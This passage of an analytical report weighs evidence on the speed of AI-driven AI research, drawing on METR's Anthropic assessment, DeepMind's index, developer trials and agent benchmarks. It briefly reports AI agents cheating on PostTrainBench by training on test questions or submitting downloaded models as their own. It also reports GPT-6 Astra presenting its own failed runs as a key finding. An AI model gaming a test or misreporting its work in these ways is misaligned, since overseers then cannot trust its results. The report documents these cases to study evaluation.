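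Longer tasks are the natural remedy, but calibrating them is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to do it. The tasks METR added in November have estimated human completion times, so errors in those estimates now directly affect the upper part of the scale. METR acknowledges in the title of its update that AI capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

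Extrapolation from the ECI is a poor substitute, because Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to models with much shorter horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such extrapolations with figures from inside companies. For September 2026, the extrapolated horizon at 80% success was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its internal work. The two figures describe different kinds of task, but someone who reads the extrapolation as a forecast of real research will badly overestimate what AI can do.

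### Public models and unreleased ones

In September 2026, Naam argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration, and the public data since then are consistent with this. Adding 15.3 points a year to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 points gives an expected score of about 166 for the leading model in October 2026, and starting from GPT-5 gives 168. The leading public models scored very close to this, so they progressed about as fast in 2026 as in 2024 and 2025.

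The usual reply is that the strongest models are unreleased. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found faster progress on Anthropic's internal version of the index. According to Globaia, METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's own mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models. Outsiders can't check those data points, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

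Delays in releasing models could hide an acceleration that began in the past few months, but are less likely to hide an earlier one. If companies release each model six months after they finish it, the public trend has the same slope as the private one and lags it by six months. An acceleration that began in early 2025 would be visible by now. To hide one for longer, companies would have to keep lengthening the delay.

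Recent changes in pace are also hard to detect while their effect on scores is small. If the pace doubled to about 30 points a year, the leading model would be less than 4 points above the old trend after three months. That is not much more than the 2 points by which Fable 5.1's published score changed without any change in the model. Because models are also released after a delay, the public ECI provides little evidence about whether progress sped up after the spring of 2026.

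### What growth in training compute adds

Growth in training compute is almost no evidence by itself, but it can help show how much of a capability trend is due to software. At the conversion rate between compute and ECI points that Cunningham and colleagues used, 15.3 points a year is the gain expected from 10.5 times the compute. Better methods therefore have to account for a factor of 3.5 if a company's training compute triples each year, or the full factor of 10.5 if its compute stays flat.

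If capabilities kept rising at the same rate, a slowdown in training compute would therefore be more informative than further growth. Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's modest training runs is some evidence of this, but it has already raised the estimates of algorithmic progress used to calculate *r*, so including it here would count it twice.

A clearer test would require experiment compute to level off as well. If the ECI then kept rising by 15 points a year while AI did a growing share of the research, that would be hard to reconcile with slow takeoff. Fast takeoff would be harder to defend if the ECI flattened within a year. Neither result has been observed, because companies are still buying chips as quickly as they can.

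### Likelihood ratio

The rate of improvement on public measures of capability roughly doubled around 2024 and then held steady until October 2026. This report estimates that this pattern had a probability of 0.45 under fast takeoff and 0.5 under slow takeoff, a likelihood ratio of 0.9. That ratio would lower a 30% probability of fast takeoff to about 28%. The speed-up favours neither hypothesis, because AI began contributing to research too late to cause it. The steady pace since then is slight evidence against fast takeoff, under which AI's growing help with research was somewhat more likely to have steepened the public trend by now. The evidence is weak because AI may still do too little of the research for a strong feedback loop to show, and because unreleased models and saturated tests could hide a recent change.

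## Measurements inside AI companies

Public test scores lag behind the models that companies use in their own research, and they don't include figures for staff or experiment compute. The companies have all of this data. In 2026 Anthropic let METR analyse some of its data, while Google DeepMind and OpenAI published a few figures themselves.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees studied Anthropic from the inside between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed employees about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations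 and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though it accepts free use of their models.

The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR compared the growth rate of Anthropic's scores since October 2025 with the earlier rate.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main method | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that figure | 1.5 to 2.8 |
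| Range across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its earlier pace. Drawing also on evidence it could not publish, METR judges overall that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

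An unchanged pace lies well outside the confidence interval, so random noise in the scores is an unlikely explanation. The choice of method matters more, since it can lower the estimate to 1.1. The choice of models also matters. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone are also consistent with Anthropic's scores jumping once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise rising at the old rate. The unreleased models don't fit that pattern, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

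METR offers two possible explanations for why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's related warning that Anthropic's comparatively slow past growth could have inflated the result. A company that starts behind can speed up by adopting its rivals' methods, but this stops helping once it has caught up. nostalgebraist offers an explanation of this kind, suggesting that Anthropic came late to large-scale reinforcement learning.

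METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with each other. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the first gains in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

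Together, the two estimates imply that AI multiplies Anthropic's pace by less than 1.9. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, its factor is 1.9^0.8, or about 1.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 1.1. This agrees fairly well with Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic was less confident in this view than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

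### What the redactions leave for outsiders to test

Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had relied on, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions and say which of them rested on redacted evidence.

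The redactions weaken the claim about causes much more than the claim about pace, because outsiders can see the AECI scores on METR's chart and fit their own lines to them. If Anthropic's models had kept improving at their old pace, an analysis with this much data would probably have shown it, so the claim that they sped up has passed a fairly severe test. No estimate of the size of the speed-up has passed such a test, because the estimates vary widely with the method.

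The 80% figure would have passed a severe test only if there was a good chance that METR would have given a much lower figure had AI contributed little. Outsiders cannot work out that chance without knowing what METR saw and how it would have read other results. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers outside Anthropic can therefore observe only that METR looked at the evidence and guessed 80%. Suppose METR would have credited AI with most of the acceleration with probability 0.8 if AI had caused most of it, and with probability 0.4 if it had not. A reader who began 50% confident that AI caused most of it would then be 67% confident.

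METR's record gives some reason to think it would have reported an unwelcome result. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the company's staff survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Many people who follow this work closely, including some at METR, had also expected a smaller acceleration. However, METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion about it.

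### Other lines through the same points

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways. METR's recent trend rises by about 29 points a year, so the earlier one must have risen by about 15. A jump at the arrival of Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. Researchers need time to benefit from a better model, so dprkay tried a version in which the slope changes ten weeks after an early Mythos became available inside the company. The new slope is then 1.69 times the old one.

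Mythos belongs to a larger family of models than its predecessors, so part of the rise may be a jump due to model size. Such a jump is evidence about whether progress is continuous. Only the change in slope is evidence about takeoff speed, and that change is smaller if part of the rise was a jump. dprkay guesses that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently. A pace that climbed through the year would favour fast takeoff more than one that rose once and then held steady, but the error bars are too wide to tell which happened.

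The chart also has fewer independent observations than points. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and score within 1.7 points of them, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate. dprkay interprets each pair as two versions of the same model.

Of the eleven researchers quoted from METR's interviews, two mentioned hiring as a cause, and one of them called it the biggest factor. A third favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, so readers know only that it has nothing to do with AI. A company can't repeat a hiring spree indefinitely, because good researchers take years to train, and hiring is not evidence that software alone could keep progress accelerating.

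### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has in fact doubled Anthropic's progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, tried to work out how much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. Capabilities improve through better methods and through more training compute. If only the methods speed up, they must more than double their pace to double the total. Methods that used to supply half of all progress would have to advance three times as fast, and methods that used to supply two thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it, and continues with 2 to 3 times.
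2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and compute stays on its old trend, then the labour uplift has to be the square of the increase in pace, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Hiring and compute growth used to offset this, but only at the old pace. The uplift must therefore keep rising merely to hold the new pace, and after several months Cotra puts it at very roughly 10.

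Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which a researcher experiences ten days for every day that passes outside. Having ten times as many colleagues would not provide the same uplift, since they would get in each other's way. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that internal models made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight because people had not thought about them for long.

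Cotra's third step is the most important. The table below applies the growth equation with an *r* of 1 and software efficiency that would otherwise triple each year. As in the second step, labour and experiment compute matter equally and compute stays on trend.

| Pace of software progress | Uplift needed at the start | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the old pace | 4 | 7 | 12 | 36 |
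| 2.5 times | 6 | 14 | 32 | 169 |
| 3 times | 9 | 27 | 81 | 729 |

In the top row, software after six months is 1.7 times as good as it would otherwise have been, so further improvements are 1.7 times as hard to find. Researchers then need about 3.5 times the usual research input to keep improving it at double speed, and the square of 3.5 is about 12.

Cotra's tenfold figure fits the top row if AI has driven the acceleration for about five months. But METR's doubling covers a full year and applies to overall capabilities, which puts software progress in the lower two rows. An uplift of 169 or 729 is implausibly large, and nobody at Anthropic reports anything like it. Under these assumptions, AI labour alone can't have sustained the doubling for the whole year. Perhaps AI became the main cause only recently, or other inputs grew faster than before.

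Improvements may also get harder to find more slowly than an *r* of 1 implies. The last figure in the top row falls from 36 to 19 if *r* is 1.4, and rises to 92 if *r* is 0.7. A year of doubled progress from AI labour alone would therefore be much less surprising if returns to research were high, as fast takeoff requires. To use METR's result as evidence of high returns, one would first have to show that nothing else sped up.

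Cotra also considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, and finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The top row of the table is a reason to doubt that extrapolation, because the uplift there has to grow ninefold each year just to keep the pace constant, and it would have to grow even faster for the acceleration to compound.

### How much of the acceleration was compute

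The input most likely to have sped up is experiment compute. Tadepalli starts from Ryan Greenblatt's model, in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here includes the work of AI systems, and compute means the chips that run experiments. Greenblatt used the model in the Redwood Research post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which casts doubt on an earlier claim of fourfold labour uplift.

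The labour needed for a given speed-up depends heavily on whether compute rises too.

| Pace of software progress | Labour needed if compute stays on trend | Labour needed if compute rises by the same factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the old pace | 3.5 times | 2 times |
| 2.5 times | 5.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 3 times | 7.4 times | 3 times |

Tadepalli argues that a sensible company would end up in the right-hand column. In Greenblatt's model, the gain from one more chip depends only on the amount of labour per chip. When AI doubles effective labour, each extra chip becomes more valuable. If chips still cost the same, the company should add them until the ratio of labour to chips returns to its previous level. Labour and compute then rise together, with labour accounting for 55% of the resulting speed-up and compute for 45%.

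Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, splits the 80% that METR's estimate credits to AI into 44% for AI labour and 36% for experiment compute, with the remaining 20% due to other causes. METR's statement that training compute did not cause the acceleration does not rule this out, because it does not cover the compute used for experiments. Some of the researchers METR interviewed also described such a shift. One said they could now "spam 10 ideas" and see what worked, and another felt limited only by ideas and compute, no longer by code.

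The calculation assumes that Anthropic could get more chips at a constant price. If each doubling of experiment compute makes the next chip about 2.5 times as expensive, the company adds less compute, and AI's share returns to 80%. The same happens if managers made less than a third of the adjustment that would have been worthwhile, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe after a whole year. Labour could also matter far more than the exponent of 0.55 suggests. But AI companies spend more on research compute than on staff, which is evidence against this if they spend on each input in proportion to its contribution.

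Tadepalli's argument also depends on a growing budget. In this model, AI raises the value of people and chips in the same proportion, so a company with a fixed research budget would have no reason to move money from people to chips. Anthropic's budget was not fixed. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year, against three- to fourfold for OpenAI, and notes that revenue pays for compute. Direct figures for Anthropic's experiment compute would settle the question, but outsiders don't have them.

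METR and Tadepalli may be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made them useful, it is fair to credit AI with the full 80%, since neither the labour nor the chips would have sped anything up without AI. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted this way. Tadepalli's own way of counting is the relevant one here, because fast takeoff, as defined in this report, is a claim about what better software does by itself. METR's figure implies that AI multiplied Anthropic's overall pace by about 1.7, while a share of 44% implies that AI labour alone multiplied it by about 1.3.

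A smaller uplift also fits better with other evidence from the same company. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Kwa (2026) assumed that this code was as good and as concise as before, and every economic model Kwa tried then gave a researcher uplift of more than 2. Others at METR disagree with the analysis. An uplift between 2 and 3 would be enough for the right-hand column of the table, but the left-hand column requires 5 or 7 at the paces needed to double overall progress.

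### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that the company had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

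If AI writes much of the code but the rate of progress stays flat, that suggests a bottleneck other than programming, as slow takeoff predicts. The 88% figure suggests that the bottleneck could be human attention. If only one change in eight goes through without a person, engineers still have to understand nearly everything the AI produces.

DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict the report in an interview published a little over a month later, on 29 November. He described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and links it to a faster launch schedule.

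Both statements can be true. If improvements have become harder to find, AI can do much of the work behind each one without making them arrive faster than before. A company can also release models more often without increasing the yearly gain in capability. Progress may even have sped up between October and late November, but that period is probably too short to show it. The October report gives a measured trend, and the measurement could have come out differently. The interview contains no measurement, and an executive might well have given the same answer whether or not the trend had changed. The report therefore deserves more weight until DeepMind publishes new data.

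The steady trend at DeepMind makes it somewhat more likely that part of Anthropic's speed-up had causes specific to Anthropic, such as hiring or catching up. If AI's help were strong enough to double progress at one leading company, it would probably speed up another at least somewhat, because the leading models are only a few months of progress apart. DeepMind's result does not refute METR's, however, since Anthropic may have better coding agents or its staff may use them more.

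### The companies' own automation figures

AI companies publish many more figures on how much of their work AI does than on how fast they progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, includes the eightfold rise in code per engineer and says that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. Anthropic adds that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Tom's Hardware reports further results from the same disclosure:

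- Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged.
- On the hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.
- Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled its speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

The share of code that AI writes is much larger than the resulting gain in labour. Suppose engineers used to spend 40% of their time writing code, and AI now writes 80% of that code without taking any of their time. They save 32% of their working day, so they can do about 1.5 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.68). Checking the AI's work would reduce this gain, and using AI for tasks other than coding would increase it. DeepMind's 88% and Anthropic's 80% are compatible because DeepMind's figure is the share of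 changes that still involve a person, while Anthropic's is the share of lines written by AI.

The 52-fold result shows impressive skill but is a poor guide to Anthropic's overall pace. Code that allows a 52-fold gain must have started out very inefficient, whereas engineers have already tuned the code behind a company's largest training runs.

In September, Barrett (2026), in *AI is now building its own successor*, reported that two leading labs had made separate disclosures in one week, both describing AI that increasingly builds its next version. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 that month gave the company's acceleration as 1.5 times or more, as Mowshowitz recalls.

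OpenAI has published data on how much its researchers use AI. According to dprkay's reading of one chart, a researcher at the 90th percentile used about $7,500 worth of tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) per day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. At list prices, that is about $1.9 million over 250 working days. If the real cost is a tenth of that, as dprkay guesses, it is about $190,000, still as much as a salary. Doubling every five weeks would multiply the cost about a thousandfold in a year, so the growth has to slow soon. Token spending is an input, like the number of chips. It indicates that OpenAI expects to gain from its agents, but doesn't measure how much more research they produce.

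Automation figures like these barely help distinguish fast from slow takeoff, because both begin with AI doing most AI research. A rising share of AI-written code is mainly evidence against the third view, that AI won't accelerate research much. The figures become useful when a company also publishes its rate of progress and its inputs, as DeepMind partly did.

### What another year of measurements would have to show

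Under slow takeoff, the pace of progress could double temporarily when tools suddenly improve. The doubling could even last if the tools keep improving and companies keep buying chips faster than before. But the pace is unlikely to keep rising without such help.

Another year of AECI scores may not be enough to tell whether Anthropic's pace has stayed constant or doubled again. If the pace stays at 29 points a year, its best score will rise by 29 points by October 2027. If the pace doubles again over the year at a steady percentage rate, the score will rise by about 42 points. METR's present confidence interval, converted into points, is about 23 to 43 a year, which is wide enough to include both figures, and saturated benchmarks could make next year's measurement less precise.

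METR would therefore need harder tests and, above all, figures for experiment compute and staff. Davidson's proposed yearly figures on what new methods achieve with the previous year's compute would also help. The table gives this report's estimates of the probability of four outcomes by October 2027. Pace again means the rate of capability growth divided by the rate before October 2025.

| Outcome over the next twelve months | Probability under fast takeoff | Probability under slow takeoff | Likelihood ratio |
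|---|---|---|---|
| Pace falls below 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Pace stays between 1.5 and 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| Pace exceeds 3, and experiment compute grows much faster than before | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.7 |
| Pace exceeds 3, and experiment compute stays near its old trend | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4 |

The last two outcomes would look identical on a chart of capabilities. A reader who saw only that chart would have to combine their probabilities, which gives 0.45 under fast takeoff and 0.20 under slow, a ratio of about 2.3. Publishing the compute figures could therefore add almost one bit of evidence if compute had stayed on trend. It would also reveal much less of Anthropic's confidential information than publishing its methods would.

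Even the strongest result would leave some doubt. AI would probably still depend on people for part of the work, and a feedback loop that passed the threshold of a 15% gain in research effort per ECI point could weaken again.

### Likelihood ratio

METR found that Anthropic's capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. This report estimates that the probability of such a finding by late 2026 was 0.45 under fast takeoff and 0.25 under slow takeoff, a ratio of 1.8. The finding is more likely under fast takeoff because high returns to research make it easier to double the pace of improvement and sustain it for a year. The ratio isn't higher because slow takeoff also allows a temporary doubling, extra experiment compute could have caused much of the acceleration, and outsiders can't check the evidence about its cause.

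Conditional on METR's finding, DeepMind's steady index had a probability of perhaps 0.5 under fast takeoff and 0.6 under slow. This multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.83, for a combined ratio of 1.5 in favor of fast takeoff. A reader who began with a 30% probability of fast takeoff would move to about 39%.

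## Controlled tests of AI on research work

People inside AI companies can't see how fast they would have worked without AI. A randomised trial can estimate this, at least for the tasks in it, by comparing work done with AI to work done without it.

### METR's two trials of programmers

METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025 and published it as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), sixteen experienced developers worked on their own mature open-source projects. They chose the tasks, and METR randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought AI was making them faster. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting.

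METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and included newer tools such as the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones took part, and the data cover more than 800 tasks. The last column of the table shows METR's times converted into working speeds.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Speed compared with no AI |
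|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| New recruits, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

METR doesn't trust the last two rows, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join the study, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided anything that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

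Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, seven of them take 9.6 hours each and three take 2 hours each, so AI saves 27% of the developer's time. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, the measured saving is 4%.

Of the tasks that remained, some developers were less likely to finish the ones they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of those. Developers who ran an agent in the background while working on something else found it hard to say how long either job had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

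METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds and that the true speed-up had grown by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" about how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates the overall speed-up in METR's data at 6%, or about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a high figure. These data don't show whether AI would have sped up the developers who did not take part by 30% or 300%.

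The first trial may have had a milder form of the same bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. The true slowdown in early 2025 may therefore have been smaller than 19%.

### What the trials mean for self-reports

In the first trial, developers worked at 0.84 times their normal speed but believed they were faster than normal, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of at least 1.19. The size of that error matters less than the fact that they reported a gain when there was none, because a self-report is evidence of uplift only to the extent that people would have reported less if the uplift had been smaller. The trial therefore doesn't justify correcting every self-report by dividing it by 1.19. Anthropic's staff said that internal models made them about 12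 times as productive, and that correction would still leave a tenfold gain.

Survey answers also depend on whether the question is about speed or value. METR (2026) asked about gains in each separately in a survey of AI use. Someone who uses AI to make a chart in one hour instead of ten has worked ten times as fast, but the chart may add little value if they would never have made it by hand. METR considers such surveys cheap and useful, but warns that people find complex quantitative questions hard to answer accurately.

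Even an accurate report of individual speed can overstate how much a team gains. *Vibe Coding* describes data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster than those gains. If AI research has similar bottlenecks, a large increase in individual researchers' productivity could speed up overall progress much less.

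### One task for everyone

Giving every developer the same task prevents them from holding tasks back. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot of this design, which Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud ran in November 2026. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further). Each worked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, chosen at random. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

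The pilot compares two models, so it does not measure the total gain from AI. But its result can be compared with Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for a self-sustaining loop, a 15% gain in research effort per ECI point. If labour is the only input to research, a 1.8-fold gain meets that threshold only if the two models are within about four ECI points of each other, or about three months of progress at the recent pace. If labour accounts for a third of the input, the models would have to be within about a point and a half.

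One short task can't settle the question, and this one was unusually favourable to AI because a clock shows immediately whether a change helped. The method is still promising, because repeating it on a dozen varied tasks with each new generation of models would show whether the gain per point is rising.

### AI agents that train other models

Other tests leave people out and let AI do a piece of research alone. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, studied post-training, the stage that turns a model that merely continues text into a useful assistant. Each test has four steps:

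1. The agent gets one of four small untrained-for-use models ("base models") and one of seven benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, coding, writing, health advice and the use of software tools.
2. It has ten hours, one Nvidia H100 chip and access to the internet, but no starter code or training data.
3. It decides for itself what data to collect and how to train the model.
4. Rank and colleagues score the trained model on the benchmark. If an AI judge detects cheating, the agent gets only the base model's score.

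The table gives their weighted averages across all 28 combinations. The last column shows how much of the gap between the base models and their developers' official versions each approach closed.

| Approach | Average score | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Base models without training | 7.5% | 0% |
| Training by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 9.9% | 6% |
| Training by Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 17.1% | 22% |
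| Base models with a few worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% | 24% |
| Training by Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 23.2% | 36% |
| Official versions | 51.1% | 100% |

The agents covered six times as much of the distance in February as in September. But prompting a model with a few worked examples, without any training, achieves two thirds of what Opus 4.6 did. Much of the agents' early progress may therefore have come from teaching models to answer in the right format.

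The official versions are an imperfect baseline for human performance. Their developers used thousands of chip-hours instead of ten, which makes the agents look worse by comparison. But each agent had to improve only a single score, while the developers wanted models that are good at everything, and this makes the agents look better. On narrow tasks, the advantage of focusing on one score can outweigh the disadvantage of less computing time. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version. On creative writing, however, Opus 4.6's models averaged 8%, compared with 70% for the official ones. A fair comparison would give human engineers the same chip and ten hours.

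In one published run, Opus 4.5 wasted scarce compute. It had ten hours but started training on about 200,000 examples, which would have taken about 15, and it had used about six hours by the time the training was cut off. An experienced engineer would probably have estimated the training time first. Opus 4.5 then switched to 20,000 examples and eventually raised the model's coding score from 0% to 37%. In some runs, agents also cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own.

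These results are from March 2026, and *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that have since improved on them by giving agents a more structured way of working, for example by organising their search for better data. RSI-Dojo generates post-training tasks on which developers can train agents. As such training spreads, a high score on PostTrainBench will become weaker evidence that an agent can handle research it has not practised.

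### Choosing which ideas to test

Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts.

This skill bears more directly on takeoff speed than most, because good predictions save experiment compute. Suppose 10 out of 100 ideas work, so a company that tests them all needs ten experiments per success. An AI filter that keeps eight of the good ideas and rejects 60% of the bad ones leaves 44 experiments and eight successes, or 5.5 experiments per success. The same chips then produce 1.8 times as many successes. Losing two good ideas hardly matters if AI can easily propose new ones.

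If AI kept getting better at predicting which research ideas will work, thinking could replace much of the experimenting, as fast takeoff requires. But choosing between two ideas already written up is easier than finding a good one among thousands, and a predictor trained on past results may fail on ideas unlike those it was trained on. A convincing test would be to have AI choose the experiments for a real project and measure how many chip-hours this saved.

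### Passing the test and doing the job

Work that passes automatic grading can still fail human review. SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark, uses automated tests to check whether AI has resolved real issues in software projects. According to the title of a March 2026 METR study, linked in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), many of the code changes that pass would not be merged into the project. METR had seen the same problem in 2025, when it gave an agent a few of the tasks from its first developer trial. The agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review.

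In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research, and graded their work by the standards it applies to its own staff. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would and had one attempt, without human help (Mantell and Stewart). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the grading criteria on average.

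Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs if a person had submitted it. A score of 65% therefore does not mean that AI can take over 65% of the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models. An error like that is worse than a missing result because it can misdirect later work if no one notices it.

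Hong and colleagues report that AI models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's style, while a staff designer produced a clean, simple one. In November Epoch AI tested six models, including the new Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

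Two features of this test make AI look worse than it would in practice. Employees can ask questions and revise their drafts, but the models had only one attempt. Epoch AI also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and now partly automates that step in its own work. If a test drops each task once AI can do it, AI will keep failing the test until there are very few tasks it can't do.

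### How much research AI can do

Like the companies' automation figures, these tests measure how much research AI can do, which doesn't help distinguish fast takeoff from slow. An agent that matched the official models on PostTrainBench would be a reason to expect automated research sooner, but its score would not indicate whether limited compute would later slow that research.

With Chan, Winter and colleagues' numbers, the feedback loop can't sustain itself until AI supplies about 72% of effective research labour. If AI still needs a person to catch mistakes like GPT-6 Astra's, it is probably below that level, so the absence of runaway progress in 2026 is unsurprising even if takeoff will be fast.

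Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks research at a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks, such as monitoring training runs, to track the share of the work that AI does. The name refers to O\*NET, an American database of the tasks in about 1,000 occupations. Epoch AI rates each research task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. It acknowledges that the ratings are subjective, but the list shows which parts of the job a rising benchmark score does not measure.

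Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose fourteen measures for companies, governments and outside researchers. Five of them bear most directly on takeoff speed:

- the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same research tasks
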